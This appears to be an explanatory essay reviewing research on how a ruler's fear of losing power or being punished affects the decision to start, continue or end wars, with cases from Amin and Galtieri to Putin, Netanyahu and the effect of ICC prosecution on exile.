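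Now suppose victory is impossible, but sending the army to the border cuts the risk of a coup from 40% to 30%. War is then worth −0.2 to the leader who fears a coup. That is better than peace, so this leader would knowingly start a war the country could not win.

### What the book found

The book's statistical analysis includes 342 crises. It again treats leaders' survival and their decisions about conflict as affecting each other, but it estimates the effects of regular and forcible removal separately.

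For an average leader of a mixed regime, raising the risk of forcible removal from 10% to 30% raises the chance of starting a crisis in a given year from 8.1% to 13.6%. That is about one extra crisis for every 18 years that such leaders spend in office. For a parliamentary leader, the same rise in the risk of regular removal cuts the chance from 1.1% to almost zero. (The levels are not comparable with those in the 2003 study, which used a different model.)

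Insecure leaders started fewer crises in the earlier study because most of them were worried about a regular removal, and those who feared a coup or revolt behaved quite differently.

The risk of forcible removal has a smaller effect at ordinary levels of danger. Across the typical range of risk, the estimated chance of starting a crisis in a mixed regime runs only from 5.4% to 7.4%. Both figures are below the 8.1% estimated for a ruler with a 10% risk of being overthrown within the year, so a ruler with a 30% risk must be unusual. The research therefore supports a modest effect for most rulers and a large one for the few in serious danger.

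### Starting wars and continuing them

The estimates don't show that mixed regimes start the most conflicts, even though Goemans had singled them out as the slowest to give up a losing war. At typical levels of risk of forcible removal, the yearly chance of starting a crisis is 6.9% to 9.1% in autocracies, somewhat higher than in mixed regimes, although the ranges overlap. In the 2003 study there was no significant difference between the two.

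The two findings are compatible because starting a war and continuing one are different decisions. A leader at peace compares the danger of staying at peace with the danger of fighting, so a dictator whose officers are plotting may well decide to fight. But dictators in Goemans's theory can survive a moderate defeat, so he might be quick both to attack and to stop. Mixed regimes are a special case in this research only for the decision to continue a losing war.

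However, the two arguments can give different predictions about when a dictator in danger of a coup will stop fighting. Goemans's theory groups leaders by type of regime, while the later book groups them by how likely they are to lose power by force. A dictator who attacks because he fears his own army can hardly rely on it to protect him after a defeat, so he may be as unwilling to accept moderate terms as the leader of a mixed regime.

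### Amin, Galtieri and Central America

Idi Amin took power in Uganda in a coup in 1971. By 1978 the economy was in ruins and the army was divided. That April, a car crash badly injured his vice-president, Mustafa Adrisi. Adrisi's supporters suspected an assassination attempt, and some army units later mutinied. At the end of October, Ugandan troops invaded north-western Tanzania, and Amin announced that he had annexed the area. Tanzania had sheltered Milton Obote, the president Amin overthrew, and exiles had invaded Uganda from there in 1972.

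An attack on Tanzania could therefore have helped Amin by giving restless soldiers something to do besides plotting, offering them plunder, and striking the country where his most dangerous rivals lived. But in some accounts, the invasion began when Amin's troops chased mutineers across the border, and he approved it afterwards. If so, the war resulted from his quarrel with the army, but he didn't plan it to end that quarrel. Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles captured Kampala in April 1979, and Amin fled to Libya.

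General Galtieri seized the Argentine presidency in December 1981, during a deep recession. On 30 March 1982 the unions held the largest protests the junta had yet faced, and the police broke them up violently. Three days later Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, and huge crowds gathered in Buenos Aires to cheer.

The junta had begun planning the invasion months before the protests, which weakens the case for calling it a diversionary war. The navy had also wanted the islands since long before Galtieri needed popular support. Galtieri seems to have thought that Britain would protest and then negotiate, so he probably saw the invasion as fairly safe. It became a gamble for resurrection only if he understood how likely Britain was to fight, or if he refused to withdraw once the British fleet had sailed because he would have lost power by retreating.

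Both rulers lost their wars and were then forced from power. Their cases illustrate what the motive might look like, but they are famous because the wars ended so badly. Many other rulers faced mutinies or mass protests and attacked nobody, and we can't tell from two cases how common either response is.

Central America between 1840 and 1918 is a better historical test, because the same small group of countries went through many revolts and wars. Presidents there often lost power to armed opponents, who could gather men and weapons in a neighbouring republic and return. Neighbouring presidents had reason to help these exiles, who might go on to lead a friendly government next door. A president who feared a revolt therefore had reason to attack the government that supported it.

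In 1863 Rafael Carrera of Guatemala invaded El Salvador and overthrew its president, Gerardo Barrios, who was executed two years later after trying to return. In 1907 José Santos Zelaya of Nicaragua invaded Honduras and drove out President Manuel Bonilla, who came back with a band of mercenaries in 1911. After the 1907 war, the Central American governments signed a treaty in Washington promising not to let leading political exiles live near the border of a country whose peace the exiles might disturb. The governments evidently thought exiles were an important cause of war.

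This is good evidence of fighting for survival, because a president could become safer by destroying a rival's base even if he gained no territory. But such a war wasn't always clearly bad for the country. If a neighbour is arming rebels, an attack may protect citizens from a civil war as well as the president from losing power. The conditions were also unusual. Armies were small and often loyal to one man, and a few hundred exiles could threaten a government. A modern ruler with a large professional army may gain much less by attacking a neighbour.

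### How reliable are the estimates?

Nobody can observe a ruler's risk of a coup directly. Chiozza and Goemans estimated it from what they knew about the ruler and country, but the decision to attack depends on the danger the ruler perceived. A dictator may know about a plot that left no trace in the data, or may trust guards who arrest him a week later. Random errors like these would usually make a real effect look smaller. The problem is more serious if something else, such as a violent political culture, raises both the risk of a coup and the chance of conflict. The two-step method can deal with this only if its assumptions hold, and some are questionable. For instance, age could affect the decision to fight as well as the chance of staying in office, because an old ruler might want one last conquest.

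In the book, Chiozza and Goemans also studied how conflict affects the time until a leader's removal, treating regular and forcible removal as independent risks. That assumption seems doubtful, since a president who hears of a coup may resign before the soldiers arrive. They tested it with two kinds of statistical test. One mostly supported it, while the other rejected it in more than a third of cases, including every case for democracies and for rich countries. These tests often contradict each other, and Chiozza and Goemans thought the results were good enough overall. They also had to fill gaps in the economic data with estimates. Such gaps can bias the results if governments are less likely to record figures around the time a leader falls.

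The gambling for survival explanation also works only if victory makes leaders safer. The estimated benefit of winning a war is not statistically significant, but clear victories are so rare that a real benefit could easily go undetected. The evidence that threatened rulers attack because they need a victory is therefore weaker than the evidence that they attack more often. The fighting for survival explanation doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on who wins.

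An approaching conflict also seems to raise the risk of a coup. Officers who think their ruler is about to lead them into a hopeless war have good reason to remove him first. Part of any simple correlation between coup risk and conflict will therefore reflect the effect of conflict on coups, which is why the book's method tries to separate the two directions. The finding also fits poorly with the idea that fighting protects a ruler. He may be in most danger as war approaches and safer once the troops have left the capital, but he would then have to take a considerable risk first.

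Other governments may also respond to a leader's insecurity. *Avoiding Diversionary Targets* (Chiozza and Goemans 2004) argues that a leader who would benefit personally from a conflict can demand more in negotiations. This narrows the range of peaceful deals, so other leaders would do better to target someone else. The study found that leaders became less likely to be the target of a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. It also cites research by Leeds and Davis on 18 democracies between 1952 and 1988, which reached a similar conclusion.

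If rivals are careful around threatened leaders, those leaders will have fewer quarrels to turn into wars, and the number of crises they start will understate how tempted they are to start them. But the 2004 study only partly supports this explanation. Chiozza and Goemans found that the risk of becoming a target had no clear effect on a leader's chance of losing office, so it is unclear what a threatened leader would have gained from fighting. The study also combined regular and forcible removal from office. Rivals may treat a president facing an election differently from a government facing a revolt, because a government facing a revolt can look easy to defeat. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran in 1980, when revolution and purges had thrown the Iranian army into disorder.

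### Rulers with nothing to fear

Some research suggests that dictators start more conflicts when they are secure in office. Valenzuela Correa and Smith found that autocrats start more disputes the longer they have ruled. Their model also implies that established autocrats put less effort into those disputes, while democratic leaders try harder to win. Established autocrats expect to survive a defeat, and any money they spend on the army can't go to rewarding supporters.

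Evidence is mixed on whether elections encourage insecure democratic leaders to gamble. Valenzuela Correa and Smith cite Gaubatz's finding that wars tend to begin early in the electoral term, when leaders are relatively safe, and Russett's finding that American presidents were more likely to use force in election years. They also give the example of Menachem Begin, who ordered the bombing of an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before Israel's election in June 1981. His party finished about 10,000 votes ahead of its main rival. But a single air strike is much less risky than a war, and Begin may have ordered it for his stated reason, to stop Iraq from building a bomb.

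The findings that autocrats start more conflicts when they are secure and when they fear a coup may both be right. Years in office are only a rough measure of safety. Amin had ruled for almost eight years when his troops entered Tanzania, but he was in more danger than he had been for some time. Galtieri had been president for less than four months when Argentina invaded the Falklands, a stage at which the model predicts caution. The studies also count different events, since many militarised disputes are too small to become crises. A secure dictator may start minor disputes because losing one would do him little harm, while a desperate one may need a bigger conflict. Testing this would require an analysis that includes estimates of both coup risk and length of rule, and counts small disputes and wars separately.

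### Disastrous choices through bad advice

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain how fear of punishment could also lead a ruler to start a terrible war by mistake, without any wish to gamble. In their model, a dictator who represses the opposition faces fewer challenges now but can expect worse treatment if one succeeds, because a successor has more to fear from a rival with a record of repression. The dictator therefore cares more about loyalty and appoints less competent advisers, which makes such a mistake more likely.

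A competent adviser is dangerous to a dictator because he knows when the dictator is weak and can judge when he would gain from betraying him. Suppose a dictator is vulnerable in 30% of years, and loses power if he is vulnerable and takes no precautions. A mediocre adviser is right about this 60% of the time and always honest, so the dictator is caught unprepared in 12% of years. A brilliant adviser is right 90% of the time, so the figure would fall to 3% if he were honest. If he lies half the time when he sees that the dictator is vulnerable, it rises to 16.5%. The dictator is safer with the mediocre adviser, but will then get mediocre advice on everything else, including whether a neighbouring country would resist an invasion.

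Egorov and Sonin stress that theirs is a theory of how repressive regimes make major mistakes, not a theory of war. Their examples include Galtieri's invasion of the Falklands and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. They also point out that Putin gave senior government posts to seven of his former bodyguards and ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not fully support the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

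Egorov and Sonin's account, like Chiozza and Goemans's, begins with a ruler who fears losing power. But Egorov and Sonin's ruler attacks by mistake, because he has spent years getting rid of the people who could have told him how bad the odds were. Better intelligence might prevent such a war, but it would do little to stop a ruler who knows the odds are bad and gambles anyway.

The invasion of Ukraine seems to fit the bad-advice account better. In February 2022, Putin had been in power for more than twenty years and faced no obvious threat of a coup, and Russian forces had prepared for a much shorter war than the one that followed. Galtieri's case is less clear. He misjudged Britain, but he had not been president long enough for his own repression to have ruined the advice he received. But the junta had been killing its opponents since 1976 and may have had few people left who would tell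 any general he was wrong.

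## Do leaders who are blamed for a war fight on longer?

Pierre Mendès France became prime minister of France in June 1954, six weeks after the French army surrendered at Dien Bien Phu. He had criticised the war in Indochina for years, and he promised to resign if he could not arrange a ceasefire within about a month. He got one in July by giving up the northern half of Vietnam, and parliament approved it by 462 votes to 13. The politicians who had run the war would have found it much harder to accept the same terms, because that would have meant admitting their own policy had failed.

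In Downs and Rocke's argument, citizens judge leaders only by how a conflict turns out. If citizens also consider who got the country into it, a successor can end the war and blame the leader who began it, an option that leader doesn't have. A change of leader could then end the gamble of fighting on, even if the regime stayed the same.

### Who counts as a culpable leader

A culpable leader is one held responsible for their country's or movement's entry into a war. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, applies the term to any leader who is in power when a war begins, or who takes over during it and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Leaders who are not culpable can blame a predecessor for the war, but some still choose to fight on. Richard Nixon, a Republican who inherited the Vietnam War from a Democrat, was not culpable by this rule, yet he kept American troops fighting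 there for another four years.

*Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok 2013) extended the rule to rebels. A new rebel leader inherits responsibility if he helped found the movement, held a senior position in it when the war began, or is related to its first leader. In a democracy, responsibility passes to successors from the same party, while in other states it passes to successors from the first leader's family or inner circle.

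Leaders who were attacked also count as culpable, since their supporters may blame them for failing to prevent the war. Prorok makes an exception for one-man regimes, where everyone who succeeds the ruler counts as non-culpable, even a close colleague, because people are likely to hold the ruler alone responsible.

### Wars between states

Croco's data in *Understanding Leader Behavior* cover 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders. Culpable leaders were more likely than non-culpable ones to achieve favourable outcomes. If they lost, they were likely to be punished at home, while non-culpable leaders who lost were usually spared.

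Croco also followed the wars month by month and found that culpable leaders were roughly half as likely as non-culpable leaders to settle for a draw or a loss in any given month. *Solving the Decider's Dilemma* (Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) covers 271 cases of a country at war between 1849 and 2003. After two years, about 25% of the wars under culpable leaders were still going on, compared with 15% of those under non-culpable leaders.

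Croco (2015), in *Peace at What Price?*, concludes that researchers should look at individual leaders instead of grouping them by regime. This challenges Goemans's theory, in which regime type is the main explanation. Croco's later study with Weeks of leaders at war since 1945 partly reconciles the two, because it found that both responsibility for the war and institutions mattered for nondemocratic leaders.

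Culpable leaders were also more likely than others to win instead of settling, which counts somewhat against the idea that they were making bad bets. Perhaps some of them were right to persist. Or perhaps leaders mostly start wars they have a good chance of winning, and successors inherit the ones that have gone wrong.

Countries losing a war often make peace without changing leaders. Of 103 leaders in Croco's data who were in power at the start of a war they were losing, 82 were still in power when it ended.

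### Civil wars

Prorok's dissertation uses a random sample of 60 civil conflicts fought between 1980 and 2010, involving 479 leaders, 193 of them rebels. The estimated chance that a war would end in a given year was 14.3% if neither side had a culpable leader, 7.3% if one did, and 4.8% if both did. If those rates stayed constant, half of the wars would end within five years when neither leader was culpable, compared with about 14 years when both were.

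The first of these figures is the least certain because two non-culpable leaders faced each other in only 49 of the 1,038 yearly observations. A few more or fewer peace agreements could have changed the estimate a good deal.

Wars under culpable leaders were also more likely to end in extreme outcomes, as expected if these leaders made high-variance choices. The chance of either total defeat or the achievement of all the leader's war aims was 68% under culpable leaders and 19% under non-culpable ones. Culpable leaders had a 15% chance of making concessions on the main issues when the war ended, compared with 61% for non-culpable leaders.

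But some of these extreme outcomes had little to do with gambling. A government that only wanted to keep things as they were achieved all its aims if the rebels gave up. Leaders who win quickly are also never replaced during the war, so almost all the easiest victories belong to culpable leaders. Prorok controlled for how long each leader had been at war, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

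*Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (Prorok 2016) extended the data to 2011 and again found that culpable leaders made fewer concessions and reached more extreme outcomes. *Led Astray* (Prorok 2018) found that wars were less likely to end under culpable leaders, especially those most vulnerable to punishment.

The theory also requires that culpable leaders have more to fear than others. Prorok tested this with the fates of 447 leaders and found that culpable leaders were more likely to be punished after doing poorly in war. In a summary of the 2016 article, Prorok says they were 65% to 96% more likely. For example, if 20% of non-culpable leaders were punished, 33% to 39% of culpable ones would be.

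Even such a large increase may not make a leader fight on in a nearly hopeless war. In the earlier example of a mixed regime, the leader would do so only if the risk of punishment was above about 87%. Prorok also counts loss of power as a punishment, so the figures include some leaders who kept their freedom.

Angola shows how much can depend on one leader. Jonas Savimbi founded the rebel movement UNITA and was leading it when peace agreements signed in 1991 and 1994 collapsed. Government troops killed him in February 2002, and UNITA signed a lasting ceasefire six weeks later. Prorok points out that the two failed agreements came with UN peacekeepers and fairly strong provisions for sharing power, which makes it harder to attribute their failure to a lack of guarantees. However, UNITA was close to military defeat by 2002, so its new leaders were less able to keep fighting and also bore less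 blame for the war.

### Who removes a culpable leader?

*Who Punishes the Leader?* (Sudduth 2021) explains why ministers and senior generals may not replace a culpable leader who won't stop fighting. They helped decide to fight, so any of them who took over would be blamed for a war that was already going badly. Junior officers had no part in the decision, and their soldiers are dying because of it. They can overthrow the leader and settle without taking the blame themselves.

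This could also be why the competing groups in a mixed regime let a leader continue a losing war. They may know the war is lost but still prefer that someone else be in charge when it ends.

Sudduth tested the idea on 311 leaders who held power during civil wars between 1989 and 2015. When government losses rose from a fairly low level to a fairly high one, culpable leaders became 56% more likely to face a coup attempt by outsiders, but their risk from insiders did not clearly change. For non-culpable leaders in peace talks, a similar rise in losses raised the risk of an insider coup from about 5% to 18% a year.

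Sierra Leone had both kinds of coup within four years. In April 1992 Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers, angry about poor pay and equipment, overthrew the president under whom the war had begun. Strasser later opened peace talks with the rebels. In January 1996 his deputy, Julius Maada Bio, removed him in a dispute over how to handle the talks and the coming election. Bio then resumed the talks.

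Sudduth concludes that culpability affects who punishes a leader but not how likely punishment is. This conflicts with the idea that a successor can make peace safely, since a peace deal can threaten the jobs and power of the people on whom the successor depends. It conflicts less directly with Prorok's results, because Sudduth studied only coup attempts during wars, while Prorok also counted other punishments and what happened after the wars. Sudduth's data include only 40 coup attempts, 20 of each kind, which is too few to firmly establish either part of that conclusion.

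### Can a leader blame someone else?

A leader who can't escape responsibility for a war might still be able to share it. Quiroz Flores and colleagues argue that the foreign minister makes a good scapegoat, because the leader can say the minister failed to negotiate a better peace. They found that replacing the foreign minister shortened wars that ended in defeat.

In the mixed-regime example, a leader with a 10% chance of victory would do better to settle if blaming a minister gave them a 14% chance of retiring safely. With a 30% chance of victory, the chance of retiring safely would have to be more than 40%. Shifting blame can therefore substitute for the gamble, and it doesn't have to be very reliable if the war is almost lost.

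The result could have other explanations, though. A leader who has already decided to make peace may appoint a new minister to negotiate it, in which case the decision led to the replacement rather than the other way around. In June 1918 Germany's foreign minister, Richard von Kühlmann, told the Reichstag that military means alone could not end the war. The generals forced him out in July for being too ready to negotiate, and Germany was defeated by November. The short interval between his removal and the defeat would look like successful blame-shifting in the data, even though that was not why he lost his job.

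Quiroz Flores and colleagues did not test whether leaders who replaced their foreign ministers were then treated more leniently, which would be the reason to shift blame. They expect blame-shifting to work better in democracies. It should be particularly hard for a dictator who has spent years telling the country that he makes all the important decisions.

Blaming subordinates can also help a leader keep fighting. A leader who dismisses a general or defence minister over a failed offensive may gain time to launch another. Whether the dismissal shortens or prolongs the war depends on what the leader wants to do with that time.

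### Blame or belief?

Leaders who start wars may care more about winning them than their successors do. They may want the territory more or have more confidence in their army. They may also find it harder to accept that the soldiers they sent to fight died for nothing, as prospect theory might suggest. Such leaders would make fewer concessions and fight longer even if nobody threatened to punish them.

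This is the most serious objection to the research, and the usual checks don't answer it. Prorok checked whether failing wars bring non-culpable leaders to power, which would make those leaders look more willing to concede. They don't seem to. Of the leaders who took over during a war, 45% were culpable, compared with 42% of those who took over when it was going badly. This shows that the state of the war doesn't explain the difference between culpable and non-culpable leaders, but it doesn't measure what the leaders believed.

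Leaders whose countries were attacked may be blamed for a war they never wanted, so their cases could help to separate the effect of being blamed for a war from the effect of believing in it. Croco's monthly results hardly changed when the analysis allowed for whether a state had entered the war voluntarily. This is some evidence against the objection, although a leader defending the country may be just as committed to victory as one who invaded a neighbour.

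Croco found that culpable successors, who didn't start the war, were also slower to settle than non-culpable successors. It is hard to attribute this to blame alone, because a successor from the same party or inner circle is likely to share the first leader's beliefs as well as the blame.

Prorok's finding that the effect is stronger for vulnerable leaders is probably the best evidence that fear plays a part, since belief in the cause shouldn't depend on how easily a leader can be punished. But rebels are among the most vulnerable leaders, and people who risk their lives to start a rebellion are also likely to be unusually committed to it, so commitment may explain some of this finding. There is good evidence that responsibility for a war matters, but much weaker evidence that fear of punishment accounts for most of the difference.

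### Putin and the war in Ukraine

Vladimir Putin is a culpable leader by any definition, because he ordered the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He also made sure that others shared responsibility. Three days before the invasion, he called senior officials to a lectern one by one, on television, to support recognising the two breakaway republics in eastern Ukraine, which became the pretext for the war. If Sudduth is right, this made the officials less likely to overthrow him, because any of them who took over would also have to answer for the war. Prorok's exception for one-man regimes suggests the opposite, that Russians would blame Putin alone and a successor from his circle would be free to settle.

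The strongest evidence that Putin was gambling is how he responded to defeat in the autumn of 2022. In September, Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in a few days. Putin then called up 300,000 reservists and annexed four Ukrainian regions, none of which his army fully controlled. He had raised his war aims after a setback, as Goemans's theory predicts of a leader who expects to be punished even for a moderate defeat. The annexations also made it harder to compromise later, because the land was now part of Russia under Russian law.

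Putin was in real danger in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose Wagner mercenaries had done some of the heaviest fighting, sent an armed column towards Moscow. Prigozhin demanded the removal of the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the head of the general staff. He held no government office, so he roughly fits Sudduth's description of an outsider. Putin moved Shoigu to another post in May 2024 and may have been shifting the blame, but he continued the war rather than using the opportunity to settle.

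There are also good reasons to doubt that fear was Putin's main motive. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests that he cared about controlling Ukraine for its own sake. Russian troops gained ground slowly through 2024 and 2025, so he could reasonably have expected to win by fighting on, and a leader who expects to win isn't gambling for resurrection. He also controlled the courts, police and television, so he might have been able to present a modest gain as a victory. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after a much clearer defeat in 1991.

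In June 2024 Putin insisted that Ukraine withdraw from all four annexed regions. During talks with the United States in 2025 he was reportedly willing to freeze the front line in two of them, but he still wanted the part of Donetsk that his army had failed to take. He might have demanded it because he feared ending the war without a prize, or because he thought he would capture it anyway, so his demands don't settle whether he was gambling. The case that he was is reasonable for late 2022 and much weaker for the later years, when he had less reason to think he was losing.

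### Netanyahu and the war in Gaza

The war in Gaza began when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Benjamin Netanyahu did not start it, but he counts as culpable under the researchers' rules because he was prime minister at the time and had failed to prevent the attack. His trial for bribery, fraud and breach of trust, charges he denies, had begun more than three years earlier.

Netanyahu's critics argue that he prolonged the war to stay in office and that he wanted to stay in office because of his trial. The first claim has considerable support. Two far-right parties in his coalition threatened to bring down the government if he ended the war. One of them, led by Itamar Ben-Gvir, left in January 2025 over a ceasefire and returned in March when Israel resumed its attacks, shortly before a budget vote that the government had to win to survive. Yoav Gallant, whom Netanyahu had dismissed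 as defence minister in November 2024, reportedly told hostages' families that the army had nothing left to achieve in Gaza.

The connection with the trial is weaker. Israeli law lets a prime minister stay in office until a conviction is final, and Netanyahu had to testify during the war. Being prime minister did help him postpone hearings. For example, the court cancelled his testimony on the day the attacks resumed in March 2025. It may also have strengthened his position when he asked President Isaac Herzog for a pardon that November. But the trial continued throughout the war, so by itself it can't explain why he accepted some ceasefires and rejected others. The threats from his coalition explain the timing better because they came and went.

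Netanyahu's defenders point out that Hamas held hostages and refused to disarm, and that most Israelis supported destroying it when the war began. Benny Gantz, an opposition leader with no interest in protecting Netanyahu from the courts, helped direct the war until June 2024. Netanyahu also accepted a ceasefire in October 2025, during his trial, even though far-right ministers voted against it. American pressure seems to have mattered more at that point than any benefit he got from the fighting.

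Even if his critics are right, their charge is closer to what Chiozza and Goemans call fighting for survival than to gambling for resurrection. Israel was much stronger than Hamas and in no danger of losing the war in the usual sense.

Blame for 7 October may have given Netanyahu a more direct reason to continue the war than his trial did. He resisted a state commission of inquiry and said that investigations should wait until after the war, so each month of fighting postponed a judgement on his part in the failure. Three weeks after the attack, he publicly accused his intelligence chiefs of failing to warn him, then deleted the statement and apologised. The head of the army accepted responsibility and left in March 2025, the month Israel resumed the war.

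## Does a safe exit make leaders readier to stop?

If fear of punishment keeps leaders fighting, they should stop sooner when they have a safe exit, an arrangement such as exile, amnesty or immunity that lets them give up power without punishment. One way to test this is to find an event that suddenly made leaving more dangerous for some leaders but not for others. Krcmaric (2014), in *The Price of Justice*, argued that this happened in October 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London.

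### What the Pinochet arrest changed

Britain arrested Pinochet after a Spanish judge sought to try him for crimes committed under his rule. It was the first time a country had arrested another country's former leader for international crimes. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim to immunity, a ruling the New Statesman (2008) called a wake-up call to tyrants. Britain sent him home in 2000 on grounds of ill health, so Spain never tried him. But Human Rights Watch (1999) had already concluded that leaders who had tortured people should not travel.

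Before 1998, even the worst rulers could retire abroad. Idi Amin, whose regime killed some 300,000 people, ended up in a villa in Saudi Arabia. After Augusto Pinochet's arrest in London that year, a ruler who had ordered massacres had to worry that a host country would hand him over. A ruler who was only corrupt or unpopular had little more to fear than before, so Krcmaric could use these rulers as a comparison group. Anything that made exile less common for all rulers should have affected both groups.

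Krcmaric counted leaders as responsible for atrocities from the year their government began a campaign that killed at least 1,000 civilians. He calls these leaders culpable, but Croco and Prorok use that word for leaders responsible for a war. The data contain 7,481 yearly observations of leaders between 1960 and 2010. The analysis controls for attempted revolutions, democracy, the intensity of any civil war, and how closely the country voted with the West at the United Nations.

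The table converts Krcmaric's 2014 estimates into percentages. Each figure compares leaders responsible for atrocities with other leaders in the same period.

| Outcome | 1960–1997 | 1998–2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds that the leader goes into exile in a given year | 7% lower | 88% lower |
| Chance that a civil conflict ends at any given time | 21% lower | 48% lower |

Only the two later figures are statistically significant; the two for 1960–1997 are not. In the later period, leaders responsible for atrocities were more than seven times less likely to go into exile than other leaders, whose exile rate had barely changed. The published article, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), puts the gap at about six times. Krcmaric also used the data to estimate the year in which the exile rate of leaders responsible for atrocities changed most sharply, and the result was 1997.

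The exile result is large, but it is imprecise because few leaders go into exile in any given year. The usual confidence interval for the later period runs from 35% to 98% lower odds. Still, chance alone would produce a change this large between the two periods only about one time in forty.

There is good evidence that leaders responsible for atrocities stopped going into exile, but only suggestive evidence that wars lasted longer as a result. Conflicts under these leaders may already have ended more slowly before 1998, perhaps because massacres make rebels less willing to settle. Only the increase in this slowdown, from 21% to 48%, could be due to the threat of prosecution, and chance would produce a change of that size nearly one time in five. The later period includes only 94 pairings of a government with a rebel group.

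### Did anything else change in 1998?

Three months before the arrest, governments meeting in Rome adopted the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). In 2014 Krcmaric dismissed the treaty as a rival explanation because it took effect only in 2002 and the court has no police force. His book, *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), treats the treaty and the arrest together as the turning point. Combining them makes it harder to credit the arrest alone, but hardly affects the argument about fear, since both events made prosecution abroad more likely.

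Changes unrelated to prosecution are a bigger problem. During the Cold War, great powers sometimes rescued allies who had lost control at home. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines left for Hawaii in 1986 on an American military plane. If brutal rulers depended on such help more than others did, their exile rate would have fallen after the Cold War even without Pinochet's arrest. Krcmaric looked separately at 1989–1997, before the arrest, and found no significant gap between brutal rulers and others. That is reassuring, although a real gap could easily go undetected in nine years of data on such a rare event.

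The kind of leader who orders massacres may also have changed. If the threat of prosecution stopped cautious rulers from ordering them, those who still did so after 1998 were probably unusually reckless or determined to die in power, and would have avoided exile anyway. Krcmaric tested for hidden traits that might affect both the decision to kill and the decision to flee, and found no significant sign of them. But this kind of test depends heavily on its assumptions, and the period includes few exiles.

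*The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) found no sign that exiled leaders' human rights records had improved since the late 1990s, as they should have if the worst rulers had stopped going into exile. This is only weak evidence against Krcmaric, because the study plots average levels of repression without a formal test and doesn't compare exiled leaders with those who stayed at home. A ruler can also jail and torture many opponents without killing 1,000 civilians.

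### How dangerous does exile have to be?

Unsafe exile can still be better for a leader than fighting to the end. In the earlier examples, keeping office was worth 1 to a leader, losing it safely 0, and losing it with punishment −3. Suppose that a leader who fights on and loses is punished at home, which is worth −3, while a leader arrested in exile faces an international trial, which is worth −2 because international courts don't execute anyone. The table shows how likely victory must be before the leader prefers to fight.

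| Risk of arrest in exile | Value of exile | Leader fights on if the chance of victory is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 75% |
| 50% | −1 | 50% |
| Certain | −2 | 25% |

With these numbers, the threat of an international trial changes the decision only for leaders with a 25% to 75% chance of winning. A leader with a 10% chance should leave even if arrest is certain. The threat of prosecution could therefore prolong many wars whose outcome is still uncertain, but it does not explain why some rulers fight on when defeat is almost certain.

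Fear of the ICC may not explain why Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought to the end, although he is the usual example of a ruler whom the court trapped. The court issued a warrant for him in June 2011, while rebels were fighting his government, and he turned down offers of refuge from several countries. He kept fighting after the rebels took Tripoli in August, when a trial in The Hague was surely better than what awaited him in Libya, and they killed him in October. Perhaps he could no longer get out, or perhaps he had meant it in February when he promised to die a martyr.

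### When the ICC prolongs wars

Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, studied whether ICC involvement affects when civil wars end. The data cover conflicts in 48 countries during the court's first eleven years. Involvement includes preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants. Prorok found no evidence that ICC involvement helped to end wars, and found that it lengthened them when leaders had little reason to fear punishment at home.

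The effect disappears when leaders are in serious danger at home. Prorok explains in *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, an article for the law website Just Security, that a leader who expects torture or execution after a peace deal has much more to worry about than a court with fair trials and relatively short sentences. The court matters more to a leader who could otherwise retire in peace.

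In extreme cases, the International Criminal Court can even provide a way out. Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander, walked into the American embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and asked to be sent to the court, apparently because rivals in his own movement threatened his life.

The ICC tends to get involved in especially brutal wars, which may be harder to end anyway, so its involvement could appear to prolong wars even if it didn't. But if this were the whole explanation, wars with ICC involvement should last longer whether or not their leaders were safe at home. The difference between wars whose leaders were safe at home and those whose leaders weren't is therefore more persuasive than a simple comparison of wars with and without the ICC.

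In Uganda, arrest warrants may have obstructed a settlement. The ICC had issued warrants for Joseph Kony and other leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group notorious for abducting children. During peace talks, the rebels repeatedly asked for the case to be dropped. Kony failed to appear at the signing of the final agreement in April 2008, and Prorok attributes this to fear of arrest. The court's supporters reply that the warrants had helped push the rebels into talks. Kony had abandoned negotiations in the 1990s, before the ICC existed, so it is unclear whether he would have signed without the warrants.

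### What prosecution prevents

The threat of punishment that keeps guilty rulers from stepping down may also deter other rulers from committing atrocities. According to Krcmaric, leaders who know that massacres will close off exile have a reason not to order them. *The Justice Dilemma* reports that leaders have been over six times less likely to begin mass killings since 1998.

This is much weaker evidence than the exile result, because it compares two periods without a comparison group. The end of the Cold War cut off weapons and money to many murderous governments, which alone could explain much of the decline. Prorok's article cites other research that fits the deterrence argument, including evidence that violence against civilians fell after the ICC took action in a country. Some of this research suggests that the court deters rebels more than it deters governments and has no clear effect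 on sexual violence.

Suppose a war kills 10,000 people a year and has a 20% chance of ending in any year. If the threat of prosecution halved that chance, the war would last five years longer on average and kill 50,000 more people. If the threat also prevented one campaign of killing on the scale of Amin's, it would save six times as many lives. Nobody knows how many such campaigns it prevents, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

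Once a ruler has committed atrocities, a safe exit may save lives immediately, but it may also lead a future ruler to kill because he expects the same treatment. Survivors can also lose the chance to be heard in court. Amin lived in Saudi Arabia until he died in 2003, and no court ever heard from the families of the people his regime had killed.

### Exile

A leader who goes into exile depends on the host government's promise of protection. Charles Taylor, president of Liberia, received one in 2003, when rebels were attacking his capital and a UN-backed court had charged him over atrocities in neighbouring Sierra Leone. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, offered him refuge and said publicly that he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. Taylor left in August, and the warring parties signed a peace agreement a week later.

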